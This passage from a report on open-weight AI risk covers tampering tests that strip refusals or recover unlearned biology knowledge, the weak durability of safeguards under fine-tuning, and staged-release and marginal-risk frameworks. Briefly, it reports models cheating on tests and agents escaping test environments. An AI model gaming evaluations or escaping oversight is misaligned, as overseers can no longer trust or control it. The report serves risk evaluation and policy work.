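| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Below o3; above the experts; within noise of the other open models |
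| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in protocols that are not available online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below o3; significantly above the other open models |

The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. On average, the gpt-oss variants did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The other two open models came out too late for this comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a slightly different result for tacit knowledge, with gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3, but that figure may refer to the model before fine-tuning. A difference of a point or two means little, because some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide.

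The cybersecurity training had much less effect. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. Scores on that test rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model, including o3, had any success without hints.

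Removing refusals didn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either, as the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of runs and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. None of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four points.

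They also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again. Their formula extends the one for independent attempts in the previous section:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as 10 independent ones, and with p at 2% the chance of success is 18% instead of 87%. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but less so for someone working on a live system.

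Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but would not substantially advance the frontier. In cybersecurity, every model they tested was well below the High capability threshold. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss exceeded them. But they may have understated how capable gpt-oss could become. Their training sets were small and contained no real zero-days, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try adding back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the benchmarks also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The finding that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download is therefore better supported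 than any estimate of the most an adversary could do with it. Scoring below o3 was also less reassuring in biology than it might seem, because OpenAI was by then treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### What later releases have tested

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 as of October. The documentation for six families described some curation of training data for safety, but only the documentation for gpt-oss reported a tampering test. The researchers caution that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

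OpenAI's test was the only reported one until the American company Thinking Machines reported testing modified variants of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model it released in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company suppressed refusals in these variants to estimate the model's underlying capabilities. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the variants gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI for dangerous capabilities and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

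Neither document gives scores for the modified variants or the budget for training them. Thinking Machines describes training the variants to comply with harmful requests, but not to be better at biology or hacking. The test is therefore a better measure of the risk from an amateur who removes refusals than of the risk from a well-funded group. OpenAI published its methods, comparisons and results in some detail, whereas outsiders have to take Thinking Machines' conclusion largely on trust.

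OpenAI's cybersecurity results for gpt-oss are a poor guide to current open models. gpt-oss failed largely because it was a weak agent, so further cyber training might achieve more with a stronger one. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performs about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

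Some developers release models with few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Testing the released version of such a model already shows most of what an amateur could get from it.

### How much ordinary tests miss

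Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testers can miss if they only try prompts. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, training it to lose biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. This produced 64 models at different stages of unlearning, and they added one that another team had published. They then tried 11 attacks on each model, five that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or internal states.

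The table gives the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
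| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

After tampering, the model scored almost as well as the original, so Representation Rerouting had left most of the knowledge in place. A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

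For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. This suggests that tampering tests are useful even when a developer keeps its weights private, because the score after fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract. The estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit. When Che and colleagues checked it against an unpublished AISI prompt attack, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. The models also all derive from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently.

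In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested, which had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size.

A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose a small and a large model both answer 10% of dangerous questions and refuse the rest. When they answer, the small model is right 30% of the time and the large one 70%, so a user gets correct answers to 3% of questions from the small model and 7% from the large one. If tampering removes the refusals, those figures rise to 30% and 70%, an increase of 27 points for the small model and 63 for the large one. A developer that tests tampering on a small version of its model to save money may therefore badly underestimate the effect on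 the full version.

A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. A model that refuses nothing has almost no gap, because it has no refusals to remove. Developers should therefore report the score without safeguards as well as the gap.

### Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Developers would have to worry less about what modifiers could do if safeguards survived fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to build such safeguards in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail, while also training the model to remain useful. They reported that their safeguards withstood much more fine-tuning than earlier ones.

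When Che and colleagues tested TAR, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the biology score by more than 10 points. However, their TAR models often lacked fluency and scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original. A developer could hardly release such a model as a useful product, so its resistance to tampering has little practical value.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that safeguards which had seemed durable could fail after small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or training settings. Researchers who try only a few versions of an attack may therefore overestimate a safeguard, because an attacker can keep trying until one works. Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to precisely described attacks.

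Later work has not solved the problem. According to a 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, the best tamper resistance that outside testers had confirmed withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but these figures are not directly comparable because one step can use many examples. At 64 examples per step, 10,000 examples amount to about 156 steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the difficulty of getting suitable training data would slow attackers much more.

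### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. Safeguards added after training failed at least ten times sooner. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

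The filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Relearning the material also takes little computing. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the formula given earlier, roughly a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The attacker also has to find and prepare the text, which may be harder than paying for the computing.

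OpenAI had less success with filtering. It screened gpt-oss's training data for harmful material and roughly halved what it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities for which the company had not reduced the biology data this way. The two models did about equally well on biology tests. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because the models may have differed in other ways, and a model can still learn plenty from half as much biology text. Casper and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how a developer filters, and that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity.

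The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use supplied information that it never learned in training, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did in the earlier textbook example. A test of a filtered model should therefore give it search tools and relevant documents. The model may use these less well than one that knows the subject, since experts generally search their own field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. O'Brien and colleagues also tried an unlearning method that stopped the model from using supplied information, but fine-tuning could undo the effect.

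Filtering training data may also leave more harmful knowledge in a model than a simple test reveals. Scale, a data company, reports that it studied open models for biological data, such as Evo 2, with Princeton University, SecureBio and others. Developers of these models filter out data on dangerous pathogens, but the researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist in the models' internal layers and that common techniques could recover it. The result may not apply directly to chatbots, which are a different kind of model, but it is a good reason to test a filtered model by tampering with it.

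Thinking Machines hopes that filtering will work in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge depends on findings in particular documents. It acknowledges that a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning. Inkling has about 140 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so developers can't assume that the paper's results apply to models of its size. Filtering looks even harder in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

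### The case for tests designed for open weights

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers' evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, overlook risks specific to open weights. It proposes four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and compares them with what developers did for 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

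The evidence from tampering tests supports their general argument. Testing with refusals and filters in place is reasonable for a hosted model, but it does not show what a model with published weights can do once users remove those safeguards. The review suggests that the usual evaluations do not settle whether most of the other 36 families are dangerous, though it does not show that they are.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes testing more capable models more heavily. Open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those that equal them would get standardised tests. This would concentrate effort on the releases that add most to what is already available. But if closed models keep improving, an open model could fall into a less demanding tier without becoming any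 less dangerous. The tiers would work better if developers also had to test any model that reached a fixed level of dangerous capability.

The framework also calls for developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change, including a change in how they release it. Under that rule, the developer in the running example could not rely on its API evaluation alone when it published the weights.

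### Worst cases and ordinary use

A worst-case test can overstate the risk from ordinary use. Most people who download a model want help with work or want to experiment, and few people have millions of dollars to spend on training a model to cause harm. If an evaluator applied the most dangerous variant's score to every download, the estimate would be far too high.

However, once one person makes and shares a dangerous variant, anyone can use it. If a modification costs $1 million and 10,000 people download the result, the cost comes to $100 per person, and the downloaders need none of the modifier's expertise. CFG counts thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child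 sexual abuse material.

This reply is much stronger for removed refusals than for added capabilities. People routinely publish models without refusals, but a criminal group that has spent millions on a better hacking model may prefer to keep it private, because publishing it would help competitors and let defenders study it. Downloaders also have to own or rent suitable hardware. Even the compressed version of Inkling requires at least 600 GB of graphics memory, or four to eight high-end Nvidia processors.

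The earlier worked example, with its 100 harmful attempts among unfiltered downloads and a success rate of 0.4, shows how much depends on republication. Suppose that a well-funded group trains a variant with a success rate of 0.6:

| Who uses the improved variant (invented figures) | Calculation | Expected harmful successes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 × 0.4 | 40 |
| Only its maker, for one attempt | 99 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 | 40.2 |
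| Everyone who attempts harm | 100 × 0.6 | 60 |

If the group keeps the variant private, the expected number of attacks barely changes, though the group's single attempt could be more severe than all the others combined. If it publishes the variant, the expected number rises by half. A developer should therefore assume that anyone who intends harm will normally use a model without refusals. It should report the more capable variant separately, with the cost of making it and an estimate of how likely its maker is to share it.

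## Deciding whether to release weights

Suppose tests show that a model without refusals completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks. To decide whether to publish the weights, the developer also needs to know what attackers can already do with other tools, how much extra risk is acceptable, and what people would lose if the weights stayed private. The EU's Code of Practice requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but largely lets the developer define "acceptable".

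*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that waited for proof of safety would never publish a capable model, so most developers rely on a comparison with what is already available.

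### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. One of their examples was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for security flaws, where they concluded that open models added little risk. The same steps look different for a criminal group that wants to use GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, to find flaws and write exploits (programs that take advantage of them):

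1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here a small group wants to break into companies through widely used software.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.
3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, scan their own code and pay outsiders who report bugs.
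4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated the search with an open model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, and its predecessor GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, according to the developer's figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can run the same model on their own code, but a fix protects only the users who install it.
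6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The fourth step no longer supports the 2024 conclusion. A benchmark score is not evidence of real attacks, but a developer can't wait for real attacks before deciding whether to release weights, because it can't take them back afterward.

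The result can depend on which models a release is compared with. GLM-5.3 scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, so it added a lot to what people could download from the same company, but nothing to the best capability in existence. The leading US models averaged about 76% on ExploitBench in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. (Different organisations ran these tests, so the scores may not be directly comparable.) But criminals can't freely use the leading US models, whose developers filter requests and ban accounts.

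Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to check whether such controls work instead of assuming they do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared the safeguards on GLM-5.3 and Claude models in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and more determined attackers might do better against Claude. The result for GLM-5.3 is easier to believe, since SaferAI had already found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI gave it.

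Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They acknowledge that their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### How small additions accumulate

A series of releases can each pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk grows substantially. Suppose every release adds 5% to the risk left by the last one. After n releases:

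total risk = starting risk × 1.05^n

| Release | Added by this release, as a share of the starting risk | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.0% | 5% |
| 3rd | 5.5% | 16% |
| 4th | 5.8% | 22% |
| 10th | 7.8% | 63% |

If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%, although each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 5%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly and warns that it could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone intending it.

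The test also favours developers that follow others. If two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can point to the other's model and report that its own adds nothing. OpenAI reasoned partly this way when it found that gpt-oss added little to existing open models. Thinking Machines did too, concluding that its Inkling models were unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous domains. Both companies may have been right, but the same reasoning would support a release even if the models already available were far too dangerous.

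One reply is that defences improve between releases. If each release raises the total risk by 5% and better defences then cut it by 4%, ten releases would raise it by only 8%, since 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008 and 1.008^10 is about 1.08. A developer that relies on this reply should have evidence that defences improve that quickly.

Another option is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. If regulators set a ceiling 20% above the risk on a chosen date, the first three releases in the table would pass and the fourth would fail. The fourth developer could object that it is being blocked because of risk that others created, and that blocking a model no more dangerous than the ones people can already download would achieve nothing. A fair rule could still allow releases that add no risk and stop any that would push the total over the ceiling. Nobody can measure society's total risk to within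 a few percent, so in practice the ceiling would have to be a level of capability on a fixed set of dangerous tasks.

Periodic review is less demanding. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai recommend that developers periodically check whether cumulative capability trends have changed the right threshold for release. They do not specify how often to check or how large a change should count. Individual developers are also badly placed to do this, because the cumulative trends depend on everyone's releases. A public body that tests models from many companies would be better placed.

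### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework, published in November 2026, judges a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what controls | Settings vary widely, and nobody enforces controls centrally |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Ordinary users and well-resourced groups all get the model at once |
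| Enabling capability | Which of the model's abilities a harmful outcome depends on | The relevant ability is what a well-resourced group could extract by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when the risk it creates, judged on the first three dimensions together, exceeds what society can absorb, which is the fourth. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next if software companies or DNA-synthesis firms strengthened their checks in the meantime. Concordia AI and Z.ai provide no scale for any dimension and ask for a holistic judgment, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model.

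They argue that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than hosted ones. In the formula from the earlier worked example, if filters and account bans stop 90% of attempts on a hosted model, a 40% success rate among the rest produces 4 successful attacks per 100 attempts. An open-weight model without those safeguards produces as many with a 4% success rate. If open release also attracts ten times as many attempts, the equivalent rate falls to 0.4%.

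How much lower the threshold should be depends on how well the hosted controls work. If they stop only a third of attacks, the equivalent rate for an open model is about 27%, assuming the same number of attempts. The framework acknowledges that hosted controls can fail, and that threat-spotting by the open-source community might allow higher thresholds over time.

A developer could also count the same risk twice when it lowers the threshold. One reason to lower it is that fine-tuning can make a published model more dangerous than the version the developer tested. If the developer has run tampering tests and uses the score of the most dangerous variant, that score already includes some of the added danger. The developer then needs to lower the threshold only for the missing controls, the larger number of attackers and any stronger variants that the testers failed to make.

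The result of the assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with restrictions. The developer might host the model, give the weights to vetted researchers, or release it in stages.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line for a specific danger, such as biological threats, and the developer suspends the release.

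Yellow-zone restrictions stop applying once anyone can download the model. A staged release that ends with public weights should therefore meet the green-zone condition before the last stage. The framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of staged release but doesn't place the model in a zone, although one of its authors made the model and could have explained the decision.

### Leaving out loss of control

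Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of human control off their list of risks. They argue that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and would add it if such evidence appeared. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside AI takeover, which they call speculative.

The framework takes its red lines, which include loss of control, from an earlier framework for frontier models in general. A model that crossed the loss-of-control line would therefore still go into the red zone, but the developer would have no analysis of how publishing the weights affects the danger.

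The evidence so far doesn't contradict the authors' comparative claim. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating instructions in its tests. Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions agents that escaped from test environments, and links to a case involving Kimi K3, another open-weight model. But closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke out of tests that summer, so these cases do not show that openness makes such behaviour more likely.

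They don't show the opposite either, and a lack of evidence means little when nobody can observe most downloaded copies. The developer also can't stop or fix an agent that runs on downloaded weights, so the expected harm from open models could be greater even if they misbehave as often as closed ones.

Publishing weights may also reduce the risk of loss of control, since some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights. This is a reason to include loss of control in the assessment and weigh both effects. Developers can already test for this risk, as Thinking Machines did when it had Apollo Research examine Inkling.

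### Specifying the attacker in advance

An estimate of misuse depends on who the developer imagines misusing the model. In a paper posted in August 2026, James Zhang proposed describing attackers by six attributes, each with several levels, and fixing the description before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer that finds its model helps experts but not amateurs could decide afterwards that amateurs were the real concern. Zhang compares fixing the description in advance to the practice in medical trials, where researchers commit to a method of analysis before they see the results.

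For the developer that plans to publish a model after six months of API sales, two profiles might look like this:

| Attribute | Lone amateur (invented) | Criminal group (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Runs published tools | Fine-tunes models and builds scaffolds |
| Prior domain knowledge | Basic networking | Has carried out ransomware attacks |
| Organisational capacity | One person | Eight people with separate roles |
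| Operational infrastructure | A home computer | Rented servers and stolen accounts |
| Financial capacity | $500 | $500,000 |
| Time horizon | A weekend | A year |

The profiles determine which variants, scaffolds and budgets the developer tests. If the model gives the group substantial help, the developer can't dismiss the result by pointing out that most users are amateurs.

Separating the attributes is useful because an attacker can be high in one and low in another. Concordia AI and Z.ai sort attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, with skill and resources generally increasing at each level. A wealthy extremist group with no programmers doesn't fit this ranking well, but Zhang's taxonomy can describe it as having high financial capacity and low technical sophistication.

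The six attributes describe what an attacker can do, but not how many such attackers exist or how strongly they want to cause harm. The developer still needs both to estimate the number of attacks. Zhang also leaves the acceptable level of risk and the rules for staged release to future work.

### Staged release

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, so that each step gives defenders time and provides evidence for the next decision. Thinking Machines proposed a version of this in July 2026. Its principle is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, and it describes several kinds of access:

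1. Trusted defenders use the model through an API, so that they can find and fix weaknesses early.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune a copy that the developer hosts. In a US government contest, the winning team fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's weights and internal workings.
4. The public uses a monitored version, which shows the developer how people try to misuse it.
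5. Anyone can download the weights.

The steps need not happen in this order, and a model may never reach the last one. But Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next step, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until a developer commits to answers, a staged release may be little more than a timetable. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the second step because it sells hosted fine-tuning.

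Thinking Machines released Inkling without this staging. It put the full weights on Hugging Face at launch on 15 July (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), about two weeks before it published the proposal. It justified this by saying that Inkling was not among the most capable models.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed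 open weights for safety reasons before. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model's cyber capability as emergent and says it grew faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company had trained the model on cyber tasks specifically to make it better at finding flaws. Z.ai must therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of the gain may have been a surprise.

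The two-week delay did little to make the published model safer. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that the training was easy to get around. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights appeared, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September, so neither could influence the release.

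Defenders may have benefited more from the delay, because Z.ai's partners could search for flaws and the maintainers of the 269 projects had some time to fix theirs. But two weeks is short, because users also have to install the fixes before GLM-5.3 can turn them into exploits, as it did with Firefox's fixes.

A developer could keep some restrictions permanently. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. CFG suggests that developers might in future release the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. This would preserve many benefits of local use, but a single leaked copy would make the weights public.

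### How far open models trail

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures this by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

As described earlier, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, which puts it four months behind. AISI also tested whole attacks on simulated networks. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

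CAISI reached a similar conclusion and also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6 (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*). AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models' capabilities slightly, because it didn't try to improve their performance with special tools or tuning. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the result doesn't apply to other risks, such as biological ones.

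GLM-5.3 came out a month after AISI's analysis. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. That would put it at roughly the level of closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues stress that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.3 does the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less reliably.

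During the lag, defenders can use a closed model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an open one that is as good. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. As an invented example, suppose that finding a typical program's flaws takes one month, writing the fixes takes two, and getting users to install them takes three. Defenders would finish a month before attackers caught up if the lag were seven months, but a four-month lag would give attackers two months in which many users were still exposed. GLM-5.3's two-week delay would extend a lag of four to seven months by about a tenth.

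The lag helps only defenders who have access to the closed model. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may not qualify for early access or be able to pay for it. A steady lag also doesn't limit the danger of open models, because they keep improving as long as closed ones do. If the frontier advances quickly, an open model six months behind it may be far more dangerous than one that matched the frontier two years ago. A release rule based only on distance from the frontier therefore has the same weakness as one based on marginal risk.

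### What openness contributes

If a developer keeps the weights private, people lose benefits that a risk estimate doesn't count. One of the best established is scrutiny by outside researchers. Much of what researchers know about how easily models lose their refusals comes from work on open weights, including the discovery that removing a single direction from a model's internal states can stop it from refusing. Developers of closed models benefit from these findings too. Some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, needs the training data as well as the weights.

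Local control matters most to organisations, such as hospitals, that can't send their data elsewhere. Communities can also fine-tune an open model for a language that large companies neglect. Open weights lower the cost of entering the market. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024. A company that builds on the published weights avoids that expense. But they doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration among chip and computing suppliers.

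Defensive use is the benefit most directly relevant to cyber risk. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies controlling them. The lower prices of open-weight models support this argument. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was weaker. Attackers pay the same prices, but defenders have some advantages, such as full access to their own systems and the chance to fix flaws before releasing software.

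Some of these benefits don't require a public download, so the developer should count only what the last step adds.

| Benefit | What people can get without public weights | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Vetted researchers can study the weights | Researchers whom the developer did not choose |
| Local control of data | Customers can run private copies under contract | Local use for people who can't get or afford a contract |
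| Competition | Rivals can build products on the API | Independence from the developer's prices and terms |
| Defensive use | Vetted defenders can use and fine-tune the model | Access for small projects that nobody vets |

The added benefits of a release, like the added risks, depend on what is already available. A developer that argues its model adds no risk because similar ones are available has to accept that many of its benefits are available too. Competition is a partial exception, since another supplier can lower prices or offer better terms even if its model can do nothing new. For a model like GLM-5.3, which was clearly more capable than earlier open models, both the added risk and the added benefit are large. Developers gain most in such cases from keeping access restricted while defenders use the model, because they can still release the weights later but can't take them back after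 release.

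## Supplying models to business customers

A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access can continue collecting evidence about risk after release. How much it collects depends on which parts of each request pass through its servers.

### One request through an API

Suppose a customer of the bank in the earlier example writes in the bank's app that a card payment went through twice. The bank's software identifies the customer and looks up their recent transactions. It assembles a text containing the bank's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the transactions and a list of tools the model may request, such as one that opens a refund claim. It sends this text to the developer's API under the bank's account.

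On the developer's servers, a classifier (usually a smaller model) checks the package for signs of misuse before the main model processes it. The main model may respond with a request to open a refund claim. The bank's software determines whether to open the claim and sends the result back so the model can continue. The developer can check the final answer with another classifier before returning it. The bank can then run its own filter, hold the answer for a clerk or show it to the customer immediately.

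The developer has now seen the bank's instructions, any account details the bank included and the model's answers, but not the clerk's decision or whether the refund reached the right person. The bank has seen all of this. If the API refuses a request, however, the bank may not learn whether the model or a classifier was responsible. Finding out how often the assistant causes wrong refunds, and why, requires records from both companies, matched request by request.

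The bank chooses the instructions, the tools and its own filters, within the developer's use policy. The developer decides what its classifiers block and, unless the contract says otherwise, how long it keeps the text. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them. By default, OpenAI can keep customer content in these logs for up to 30 days, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. It can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm.

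### The same request through a cloud platform or a private copy

If the bank buys the model through Amazon Bedrock, the package goes to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts it owns and runs, one for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to these accounts, so it can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers. The bank still sets the instructions and tools. AWS can run the classifiers, and *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* says AWS may look for breaches of the developer's use policy as well as its own.

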